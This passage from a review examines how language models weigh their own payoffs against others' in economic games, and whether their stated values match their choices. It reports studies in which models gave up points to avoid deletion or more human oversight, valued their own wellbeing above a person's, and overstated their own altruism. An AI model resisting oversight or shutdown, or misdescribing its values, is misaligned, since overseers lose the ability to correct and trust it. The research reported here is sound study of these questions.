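The difference in b is large in practice. A player with b = 0.5 gives up one token only if the partner gains more than one, whereas a player with b = 0.95 does so only if the partner gains more than 19.

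A habit of picking the middle option is unlikely to explain the whole result, because about a hundred of the questions in the six social tasks have only two options and so no middle. It might explain some of the even weights, since several tasks ask the model to choose a point along a budget.

Poor planning can't explain the gap either. Abels and colleagues used the elicitation estimates to predict what the models would do in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was greatest in the public goods game for Muse and Qwen, which kept their own payoffs high and left the partner with little. Gemma did the same to a lesser extent.

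The partner's better results in the other two games aren't evidence of altruism. Suppose the partner in the common-pool game puts in 4 units of effort, and each unit of either player's effort makes a profit of 0.2 × (18 − total effort) tokens. A selfish player puts in 7 units and ends the round with 19.8 tokens, while the partner has 15.6. Putting in more would lower the profit on every unit enough to reduce the player's own earnings.

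With b = 0.5, the player would put in 5 units, giving up 0.8 tokens so that the partner gains 1.6. But any b above 0.8 leads to the same choice as complete selfishness, so the player's choice in a scenario like this wouldn't reveal mild altruism.

### A check with personas

Personas help show whether the gap in b comes from the estimation method. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 of them, each a short paragraph describing what the model should care about. One cared only about its own material outcome, another weighted its own and other people's outcomes equally, and some wanted outcomes to be as unequal as possible. All of them implied definite target weights, except one that was indifferent to everything.

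For personas that gave the partner's payoff no direct weight (target b = 1), the average estimate was 0.95 in the games and 0.99 in the elicitation tasks. For personas that directly valued only the partner's payoff (target b = 0), the averages were 0.07 and 0.04. Both methods can therefore detect strong selfishness and strong altruism, so the gap without a persona is probably a real difference in how the models choose.

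Across all the weights and personas, the correlation between targets and estimates was 0.92 for the collective-risk game, 0.89 for public goods, 0.87 for the common pool and 0.83 for elicitation. These figures are high partly because many of the targets are extreme. The average estimates show that a persona can have the right broad priorities but a balance between them that is far from the target.

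| Weight | Target | Games | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Money | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Environment | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Taste for unequal payoffs | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Weights estimated from the games barely differed between a target of one third for money and a target of one half. The elicited weight on the environment was 0.21 for personas whose instructions never mentioned it, perhaps because the models favour environmental charities by default. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

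The environmental comparison is also less direct than the comparison of b. In the elicitation tasks, a token for the environment goes to a cause, whereas an environmental unit in the games is a number that doesn't stand for any physical quantity. A model could sensibly give that unit less weight.

### Why the partner might count for less

Unlike the recipient in the allocation tasks, the partner in the games is described in the prompt as following a fixed rule, and a model might treat such a partner as one of the game's parameters, like the threshold or the resource's growth rate. People seem to do something similar. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants in a prisoner's dilemma initially cooperated less with a partner described as a rule-based AI than with one described as a language model. They said they defected early to find out how the rule-based partner would punish them, and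 they attributed its defections to its code.

Models told to care about others raised the scripted partner's payoff, so they can treat the partner as a recipient. This doesn't show whether they do so by default, and Abels and colleagues didn't vary the partner's description.

A matched experiment could settle this. A one-round public goods game with a partner who always contributes 5 tokens is a choice among eleven pairs of payoffs. An experimenter could present the same pairs as a contribution alongside a scripted partner, as a contribution alongside a person who has already chosen, and as a plain allocation. If b were high only with the scripted partner, the cause would be how the partner was described. If b were high in both contribution games, the cause would more likely be the game's wording or apparent complexity.

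Every public goods and collective-risk scenario describes the choice as a community contribution, and the common-pool game refers to a community resource, so the wording doesn't openly invite competition. However, the prompts also include payoff rules and, after each round, both players' earnings and running totals, which may make the task look like earning as much as possible. Abels and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kirshner, Pan and Wu whose title describes models as *Prosocial when simple and cold-hearted when complex*. Cook and colleagues likewise found that hiding the social context of a dictator game moved choices towards the model's own payoff.

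A difference in how much the models reasoned is another possible cause. According to the supplement, they answered the elicitation tasks with low reasoning effort, but it doesn't give the setting for the games. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), models with 32, 70 and 72 billion parameters cooperated every time when they answered a prisoner's dilemma directly, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama almost always defected. When the models first reasoned step by step, the 70-billion-parameter Llama switched to defection. The other two large models, both Qwen, also moved towards defection on average, though results varied widely between runs. If the three models tested by Abels and colleagues reasoned more in the games than in the elicitation tasks, this alone could have reduced the weight they appeared to put on their partner's payoffs.

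The fitted utility function also has no term for reciprocity. Some of the scripted partners contributed little or nothing, and a model that was generous only to generous partners would look selfish against them. Reciprocity probably isn't the main explanation, because other scripted partners contributed a lot and the overall estimate was still close to b = 1. Separate estimates for each partner rule would show how much reciprocity matters.

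Other evidence suggests that at least some larger models would behave differently. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often cooperated even in the final round, which a player with b near 1 would rarely do. However, GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated.

The wider literature doesn't offer a firmer prediction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which reviews comparisons with human play, describes models as "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people and calls the direction of the differences strikingly consistent. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, converging on the Nash equilibrium means defecting, so models would fit that description whether they cooperated more often than people or defected more often.

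### Prediction from one game to another

The estimates carried over between the games much better than from elicitation to the games. Abels and colleagues took all the parameters fitted in one game, including those for mistakes, and used them unchanged to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a benchmark that used the persona's target weights and assumed nearly perfect play.

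The transferred model usually predicted the exact choice at least as often as the benchmark did. It did slightly worse when predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and when predicting Muse's public goods choices from its common-pool choices. Choices in the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two games, perhaps because the collective-risk game combines an immediate personal cost with a loss that the players can avoid together.

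The transferred model also assigned higher probabilities to the language models' choices than the benchmark did. The benchmark was easy to beat on this measure because it gives almost no probability to anything except its single best action, so it scores badly whenever a language model chooses something else. The transferred model's predictions of the resulting payoffs and environmental outcomes were more mixed, and those from the common-pool game to public goods were always worse than the benchmark's.

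This transfer is limited evidence of a stable default preference, because the scores average over the 23 personas with target weights. A model told to care only about itself receives the same instruction in every game, so its choices should be somewhat consistent. The evidence about defaults comes from the condition without a persona, where b was near 1 for all three models in all three games. This agreement is informative, but the games share the same kind of scripted partner and style of prompt.

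Within each game, Abels and colleagues also found that the estimated weights predicted choices in new scenarios better than the persona's target weights did, even when the researchers refitted the parameters for mistakes around the target weights. The departures from the instructions therefore follow a pattern that repeats in new scenarios. Estimating the weights while assuming nearly perfect play also gave worse predictions.

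All of these comparisons use the same utility function, and none tests it against a simple rule such as "contribute nothing", which might do nearly as well for a model that rarely contributes. Each persona and each game had only one wording, so rephrasing either could change the estimates. Abels and colleagues also caution that a joint fit doesn't uniquely separate preferences from mistakes.

### People's weights across games

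People's social preferences aren't fully consistent across games either. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had 72 people play four games for real money and analysed the 61 whose answers allowed a clear estimate of Fehr and Schmidt's parameters. They estimated α, the dislike of earning less than the other player, from the lowest offer each person would accept in an ultimatum game. They estimated β, the dislike of earning more, from the smallest equal payment to both players that each person would choose over keeping £20 and leaving the other with nothing.

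They then used β to predict other choices. They first compared the predicted and actual totals for the group, then checked whether the individuals predicted to make each choice were the ones who made it.

| Prediction | Group totals | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| People with β above 0.5 offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 people had such a β, and 29 offered half | 18 of the 33 offered half, as did 11 of 26 with a lower β |
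| People with β below 0.3 contribute nothing to a public good | 20 people had such a β, and 17 contributed nothing | Only 7 of the 20 contributed nothing |
| People with β below 0.3 defect after a partner cooperates | 20 people had such a β, but 38 defected | 16 of the 20 defected, compared with 22 of the other 41 |

The theory roughly predicts the totals for ultimatum offers and public goods, but it predicts individual behaviour poorly. In the prisoner's dilemma, its prediction of the total is badly wrong, though it has some success in predicting what individuals do. A study of totals alone would have missed most of these results.

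Still, people who repaid a partner's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to make higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49) and contribute more to the public good (0.41). Blanco and colleagues suggest that different games bring out different motives, and that explaining their data would require one β for dividing money and another for situations where reciprocity matters. They expect a fitted model to predict reliably only in games where the same motives dominate.

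The language models' weights similarly differ between passive recipients and interacting partners. Abels and colleagues argue that researchers trust elicitation tasks for people because the scores predict their behaviour when money is at stake, but these human results show that such predictions can fail for individuals.

The two failures differ, however. Each person made only a few choices per game, while the language models made thousands, so noise must have weakened some of the human correlations. In two of the three predictions about people, the totals were also close to what the theory implied, and the errors were in which people made which choices. For each language model, the estimated weight itself shifted from equal weighting of the two payoffs to near selfishness.

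### When the partner's rule is unknown

Abels and colleagues told the model its partner's rule, so they could take its beliefs as given and estimate its preferences. Other inverse-game studies take the payoffs as given and estimate how players think about each other. According to Abels and colleagues, *Escaping the Nash Trap* (Xu and others, 2026) uses choices in one-shot games to infer what language models assume about their opponents' reasoning.

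Researchers often measure strategic reasoning in levels. A level-0 player ignores what others will do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, applied this approach to three standard models and three reasoning models. The standard models showed little strategic reasoning, while the reasoning models often matched or exceeded people. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models and found that the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games. An upgrade that changes only how well a model anticipates its partner could therefore look like a change in b.

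Repeated games make the problem harder because a model must learn about its partner as it plays. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the prompt told models that their opponent was one of two types, and the models had to infer which from its moves. Their inferences became less accurate as identifying the type took more reasoning steps.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracked a model's beliefs while it reasoned about a scripted opponent. Reasoning helped the model identify opponents that always cooperated, moved at random or stopped cooperating for good after one defection, and choose the best reply to them. But against tit-for-tat, which copies the player's last move, the model did better before it began reasoning.

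Preferences are especially hard to estimate from play against tit-for-tat. A selfish player should usually cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the player's previous move, but should defect against one that always cooperates. If a model with b = 0.7 mistakes a tit-for-tat partner for an unconditional cooperator and defects, an analyst who assumes the model identified its partner correctly will attribute the defection to poor planning or a preference for unequal payoffs.

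## Whether models' statements match their choices

Asking a language model how it weighs its partner's payoff is useful only if the answer predicts what the model does. Several studies report that models' statements and choices don't match, but these studies make three different comparisons. The table shows what a mismatch would look like for each comparison in a game about money. The model's own payoff is listed first, and b is the weight on that payoff.

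| Comparison | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| A general principle against choices in context | The model endorses equal sharing, then keeps 80 of 100 dollars |
| Stated choices against one another | The model prefers (50, 50) to (80, 40), but (80, 40) to (60, 60) |
| The model's account of its objective against the objective fitted to its decisions | The model claims to weight both payoffs equally, but the fitted b is 0.9 |

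The gap that Abels and colleagues found between allocation tasks and repeated games is a separate matter, since both sides of it are choices.

### General principles and choices in context

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether models act on the principles they endorse. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each to the models in ten paraphrased versions. They then described specific situations, changed one detail at a time, and counted how often the model chose the option that fitted the principle. The deviation is the difference between the two rates:

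$$D = \left|\,p_{\text{context}} - p_{\text{general}}\,\right|$$

The abstract refers to four models, but the main table of results covers two. These are the average deviations for some of the categories.

| Category | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocity | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| All questions | 0.37 | 0.36 |

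Some deviation would appear even if the model behaved identically in both settings. Suppose it favours a principle 70% of the time, both in general and in context, and gives ten answers in each setting. Sampling noise alone would then produce an average deviation of about 0.16. The fairness results are not far above that, but GPT-4.1's result for reciprocity is much too large to come from noise alone.

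Gu and colleagues define a preference deviation as a switch in which principle the model favours, but D doesn't show whether a switch occurred. D is 0.20 both for a model that goes from 90% to 70%, which still favours the same principle, and for one that goes from 60% to 40%, which has switched. Their other measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares whole probability distributions and is higher for the model that didn't switch (0.15 against 0.08).

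A bigger problem is that the general and specific questions are often about different things. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. The specific version casts the model as Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and has it choose between two women. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and still choose the richer woman for Peter without contradicting itself. Lydia Nottingham, who later worked on another study of this gap, objects to giving the model a human identity and to treating a forced choice between "he" and "she" for a nurse or an engineer as evidence of gender bias.

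A yes-or-no principle is too coarse to express the weight in a social preference. A player with b = 0.75 gives up a dollar only if the partner gains more than three. Suppose a researcher asks this player whether people should make sacrifices that help others more than they cost. Either answer will seem to contradict some of the player's choices, even though its preferences are consistent. A yes will seem to conflict with refusing to give up a dollar so that the partner gains two, and a no with giving up a dollar so that the partner gains four.

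### Letting the model decline to choose

Both parts of that experiment forced the model to choose one option. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by also letting 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends".

They used 16 values that an earlier project had drawn from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. To get a stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values it put first and counted the wins. To get a ranking from choices, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflict, then scored the values with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation,

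$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the number of places by which a value's position differs between the two rankings and n is 16. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings average 0.

The last column of the table shows whether more capable models had a higher correlation between statements and choices. It covers the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance.

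| Value questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between statements and choices | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| May decline | Must choose | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

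So the same model can appear almost unable to describe its priorities or fairly good at it, depending on which answers the researcher allows. At a correlation of 0.2, a value typically moves about 5.8 places between the two rankings, only slightly less than the 6.5 or so expected if the rankings were unrelated. At 0.7, it typically moves about 3.6 places, so the stated ranking would still be only a rough guide to the model's choices.

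Mahajan and colleagues argue that the option to decline helps because it removes weak preferences. When a model has no preference between privacy and respect, a forced answer depends on incidental features of the prompt and distorts the ranking. That seems right, but removing these answers can leave very little data. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so with one question per pair, a model that declines 90% of the time gives only 12 answers to rank all sixteen. The rate of declining on the value questions ranged from 48% to 100%.

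Many models declined so often in the dilemmas that their remaining choices couldn't support a ranking, so the low correlations in the last row don't show that models contradict themselves. The evidence for a link with capability is fragile. The link appears under only one of the three protocols, and a correlation on the same data that uses scores instead of ranks is 0.42 and not statistically significant.

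The option to decline would be useful in money games too. A linear player with b = 0.5 is indifferent between all divisions of 100 dollars, but if it has to choose one, it may well choose an even split and appear to prefer equality. If a language model reported no preference among the divisions, that would be evidence for the linear model and against inequality aversion.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models' choices match their stated rankings by putting each model's ranking in its system prompt before the dilemmas. This helped a few small models, but it often lowered the correlation between rankings and choices, and consistently did so for the Claude models. A list of priorities evidently doesn't work as an instruction, at least when it ranks 16 values.

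### Coherent utilities and the replies

Other researchers have compared stated choices with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They swapped the order of the options and fitted a utility to every outcome, with the probability of preferring outcome x to outcome y given by

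$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula works much like the logit models used for b.

The utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow. They describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences, so the agreement is mostly between hypothetical answers. In a further test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. This is far better than guessing among many options, but many answers still departed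 from the fitted utilities.

From GPT-4o's choices, they calculated that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and they call it selfish. This is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' finding that b = 0.5 best fitted its choices in money games. A model may weigh other people's money and wellbeing differently, in which case neither result gives its general weight on other people.

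The exchange rates are also less solid than they look. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for N units of each good,

$$U(N) = a\ln N + k$$

and found the quantities at which two curves are equal. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta k/a}$, where Δk is the difference between their constants. With Δk = 0.5, the rate is about 2.7 to 1 when a = 0.5 but about 12 to 1 when a = 0.2. A model that hardly responds to quantity will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it only mildly prefers one good to the other. This could explain part of the finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when someone asks it outright, which is a mismatch between its account of its values and the fitted objective.

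Later work supports the finding that these utilities predict new choices of the same kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four topics, including religion and public policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average and at least 89% in every case.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Incoherent Values?* They point out that a fixed set of choices will often fit some utility function, and they ask whether the preferences extend sensibly to altered outcomes. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of 100 of the original outcomes, giving each a seven-step scale. Each step might, for example, offer a species more protection. If a model prefers the fourth step to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer the fifth step to that outcome.

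The researchers compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, and checked whether the model chose the ladder's outcome at least as often at each higher step. On average, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences met this condition. The models weren't confused about the order of the steps, because they chose the better one 97% of the time when they compared two steps directly.

The next table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning both off and on. The last two columns give the share of sequences with a statistically clear upward trend.

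| Model | No dips, reasoning off | No dips, reasoning on | Clear trend, off | Clear trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% | 64% | 58% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% | 90% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% | 79% | 76% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't rise with scale and that reasoning improves it. The first conclusion is based largely on GPT-5.4 doing worse than its Mini version. That is a good counterexample, but it can't rule out a general trend across the much wider range of models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

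The second conclusion needs more care, because a model that always or never prefers the ladder's outcome has no dips even though its choices don't respond to the steps. With reasoning on, clear trends became less common in all six models, so some of the apparent improvement may come from more of these flat sequences. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score for avoiding dips but also the lowest share of clear trends.

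The test for dips is also strict, since a single small reversal among seven steps counts as a failure. A simple formula based on the steps still predicted held-out choices well. The two studies suggest that models' stated preferences have a real overall order but that the details are unreliable. An estimate of b could be reliable despite this noise if it averages over many questions, but probably not if it depends on a few close comparisons.

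### Costs that fall on the model

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models make coherent trade-offs when the outcomes affect the model itself. In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3, scores that many points, and is told to score as many as it can. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each severity from eight models, which gave 48 combinations of model and version.

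Only five of the 48 combinations (10%) were judged meaningfully coherent. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up points gradually as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. In the other four, the model switched abruptly at a threshold. Another 17 combinations showed weak trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

The low total is partly due to how the researchers defined coherence. A model that picks 3 every time counts as having no trade-off, even though it is following its instructions consistently. A selfish player in a money game would look the same.

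The classification can also miss a model that does make trade-offs. The study counted a trade-off as coherent only if the choice rate moved in one direction across all eleven severities. If a model's true probability of picking 3 fell steadily from 95% to 5%, 50 answers per severity would still show at least one reversal by chance most of the time, and the model would fail. GPT-4o's choice rate varied by 90 percentage points across the severities of capability restrictions, but the study classed the trade-off as weak because the pattern was irregular.

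Using a less strict measure, the same study found a statistically significant response to severity in 23 of the 48 combinations. This is evidence that many models react to such penalties, but weaker evidence that they weigh them in a unified way. GPT-4o responded to all six categories, while Claude Opus 4.1 responded only to deletion.

### Models' descriptions of their own objectives

No model in these experiments was asked to describe its objective in numbers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft Research asked models to do so for medical decisions. The models read a patient's details and chose to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate session, they estimated the probability p that the patient was ill.

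The researchers then looked for three costs that would explain the decisions: the cost of a false alarm, of a missed illness and of deferring. The expected cost of each action is

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_{D}$$

If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, the best policy is to diagnose when p, the probability of illness, is above 50%, rule the illness out when p is below 12.5%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues estimated the penalties with a logit model whose noise level they fixed. Fixing it is harmless here, unlike in Mei and colleagues' logit model, because the overall size of the penalties can adjust and Yamin and colleagues interpret only the ratios between penalties.

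Yamin and colleagues also asked each model which costs it would use, in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often the model's decisions matched the best action under each set of costs, averaged over four medical problems.

| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the case | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, prompt includes the model's own p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
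| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's description of itself matched fewer of its decisions than choosing at random among the three actions, which would match a third. Llama's description for particular cases predicted its decisions almost as well as the fitted costs did, but only because neither predicted them well.

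The comparison favours the fitted costs, since Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost close to zero will fit any model that always defers. Suppose such a model reports costs of 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed illness and 2 for deferral. Under those costs it should never defer, because diagnosing every patient as ill costs at most 1 per patient, which is less than the cost of deferring. The reported costs sound reasonable for a doctor, but they would match none of the model's decisions to defer.

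A separate test gives better evidence that the fitted costs are meaningful. The researchers told the models to use particular costs and measured how much their decisions improved when judged by those costs. Decisions tended to improve more where the fitted costs implied more room for improvement (a correlation of 0.56).

But the fitted costs weren't stable either. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, the models deferred less and the fitted cost of deferral rose. A player with fixed costs should have decided the same way with or without its own estimate. Because the fitted cost changed, no single self-report could describe both sets of decisions. At least part of the mismatch therefore comes from changing preferences, and the rest could come from models describing their preferences poorly.

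### Self-reported altruism and giving

Mei and colleagues had both versions of ChatGPT play the games and fill in a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, one of which is agreeableness, a tendency to be kind and considerate. GPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than only 32.4% of people, and GPT-3.5 scored higher than 17.2%. Yet both chatbots gave away more money than people usually do, and GPT-4 gave half every time.

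GPT-4 could be less agreeable than the people who answered the questionnaire and more generous than those who played the games without any inconsistency. Mei and colleagues treat agreeableness and the tendency to cooperate as distinct, and the two human groups were different people. The questionnaire respondents were 19,719 users of a public personality test, while the players were mostly students. GPT-4 was both more agreeable and more generous than GPT-3.5, so the scores and choices agree when the two chatbots are compared.

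A trait may also predict different behaviour in models than in people. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) simulated the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. In an earlier human study, more agreeable people were willing to give stronger shocks, presumably because they found it harder to refuse the experimenter. Language models prompted to be highly agreeable instead withdrew early. The prompt seems to have worked as an instruction to be good. Researchers therefore can't predict what a model will do from how people with the same trait score behave.

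*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) directly compared models' self-reported altruism with their choices. Self-reported altruism averaged 77.5%, while the models made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time. Three quarters of the models overstated their altruism. Mistral Large had one of the larger gaps, with self-reported altruism 19 percentage points above its rate of altruistic choices.

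The direction of the gap is plausible, since training may reward a model more for expressing kind values than for acting on them, as the study suggests. Its size is harder to interpret, because a self-rating of 77.5% and a choice rate of 65.6% are comparable only if the rating is a prediction of how often the model will choose altruistically. The choice rate also depends on how much the model must give up to choose each altruistic option, so changing the payoffs could make the same model appear to overstate or understate its altruism.

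### What a mismatch can show

If a model's preferences are unstable, no statement can match them. The correlation that a study observes depends on how reliable both measures are:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_s R_c}$$

Here $R_s$ is the correlation between two repeats of the stated measure, and $R_c$ is the same for the choices. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, we should expect an observed correlation of at most 0.63, even if the underlying priorities match perfectly. A study that doesn't report these reliabilities therefore can't show that the model misdescribes its own values. Mahajan and colleagues' higher correlations may come from better reliability, since letting the models decline removed the answers most likely to change.

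Another possibility is that the two tasks measure different things. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson had eight models rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm. All eight trusted the human more, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. The models then saw ten past predictions from each and bet on one of them. They bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, although the human was the better predictor half the time.

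The gap between the ratings and the bets may come partly from the information the models had. They saw performance records only when betting, so a model could reasonably trust doctors in general and still bet on an algorithm with a better record. But the bets were also biased towards algorithms. In every task, one predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and five of the eight models picked the better one significantly more often when it was the algorithm.

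A money game could distinguish these explanations from poor self-knowledge. The researcher first estimates b from the model's choices under many wordings, then asks it in separate sessions to predict those choices. Finally, the researcher asks for the smallest gain to the partner, g, that would justify giving up one dollar. In the linear model, g is b/(1 − b), so an answer of two dollars implies a b of about 0.67.

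| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The b fitted to choices changes a lot with the wording | The model has no stable weight to report |
| The fitted b is stable, but the model predicts its choices badly | Poor self-knowledge |
| The model predicts its choices well, but its stated g implies a different b | The question about g measures something else, such as what the model considers right |

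A model might correctly predict that it will choose an even split just because even splits are common, so accurate self-predictions would need a further check. If a second model that knows nothing about the first predicts the first model's choices equally well, the first model's accuracy isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

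## Changing how much weight the partner gets

An estimate of b, the weight on a model's own payoff, summarises the model's existing choices but can't identify what causes its generosity. To find causes, researchers can change a model's instructions, training or internal activity and check whether its choices shift as they would if b had changed. These experiments have found several ways to make models more or less generous, but none has shown that the effect amounts to a change in b.

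### Instructions with adjustable scores

The easiest intervention is to assign the model a role in the prompt. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), GPT models given a selfish or competitive role gave nothing in the dictator game, while those given a cooperative or altruistic role gave the most. Extreme persona instructions in Abels and colleagues' study likewise moved b close to 0 or 1.

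Horton and colleagues gave each persona a single goal, whereas Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, told GPT-4o how much it cared about the total payoff, its own payoff and fairness, each on a scale from 1 to 10. They searched for three personas, each with its own set of scores, whose combined choices best matched the human results in six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games.

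| Persona | Total payoff | Own payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The personas' choice rates differed from the human ones by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 42 for GPT-4o without a persona. As a control, Manning and Horton replaced the three motives with fondness for the television show *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. No scores on those scales brought GPT-4o closer to the human choices than it was without a persona, so the content of the instruction matters.

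They then tried the same three personas on 20 two-stage games, in which Person A either takes a fixed allocation or lets Person B choose between two others. The gap fell from 52 points to 17 for Person A and from 29 to 15 for Person B. Judging by the published human choices, a coin toss would have missed by about 21 points for Person A and 27 for Person B. The personas therefore did much better than chance at predicting Person B's choices between fixed allocations, but only slightly better for Person A, whose choice also depends on what Person B will do.

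The last test used eight new three-player games and 494 new participants, and Manning and Horton registered the personas' scores in advance. The gap fell from 26 points to 21, a modest improvement.

The scores shouldn't be read as weights in a utility function. Persona A has a high score for all three motives, so the scores don't specify how GPT-4o should trade them off. The researchers also tried only 20 of the many millions of possible combinations, so other scores may fit equally well. Because they chose the scores to match human behaviour, a good fit is only weak evidence about GPT-4o's own preferences. The experiment does show that GPT-4o can turn a description of motives into suitable choices in games that the researchers didn't use to set the scores.

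### Training towards a known utility function

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and researchers can generate the training answers from a utility function they choose. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o this way in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*.

They first measured how GPT-4o played without extra training. In their sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In one version, mutual cooperation pays 45 each, mutual defection pays 15 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while the other player gets 10. As second player, GPT-4o cooperated after cooperation in 90% of sessions and after defection in 2%. No linear player would both repay cooperation and answer defection with defection, because the first requires a b below 0.44 and the second requires one above 0.94.

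GPT-4o's choices also hardly changed with the payoffs. Across six versions of the game, it repaid cooperation 90% to 100% of the time, while the human rate ranged from 15% to 50%. The table below shows the revised paper's estimates of GPT-4o's guilt about being ahead and envy about being behind. These estimates are lower than those in the earlier summary.

Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o on answers that maximise

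$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(s,\hat{s}) + \kappa\,\pi(s,s)$$

Here π(s, ŝ) is the player's own expected payoff from strategy s, given its beliefs ŝ about the partner, and π(s, s) is what the player would earn if the partner used the same strategy. κ is 0 in the selfish version and 0.5 in the moral version, which follows Kant's idea of acting as you would want everyone to act. The function does not include the partner's payoff, so κ is not equivalent to 1 − b.

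Each version learned from 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas, each with worked reasoning and the best answer. Lu and colleagues then had both versions play the same game, as well as a trust game and an ultimatum game, and fitted a utility function to their choices that also allows for guilt and envy.

| Parameter | GPT-4o before training | Selfish: target | Selfish: fitted | Moral: target | Moral: fitted |
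|---|---|---|---|---|---|
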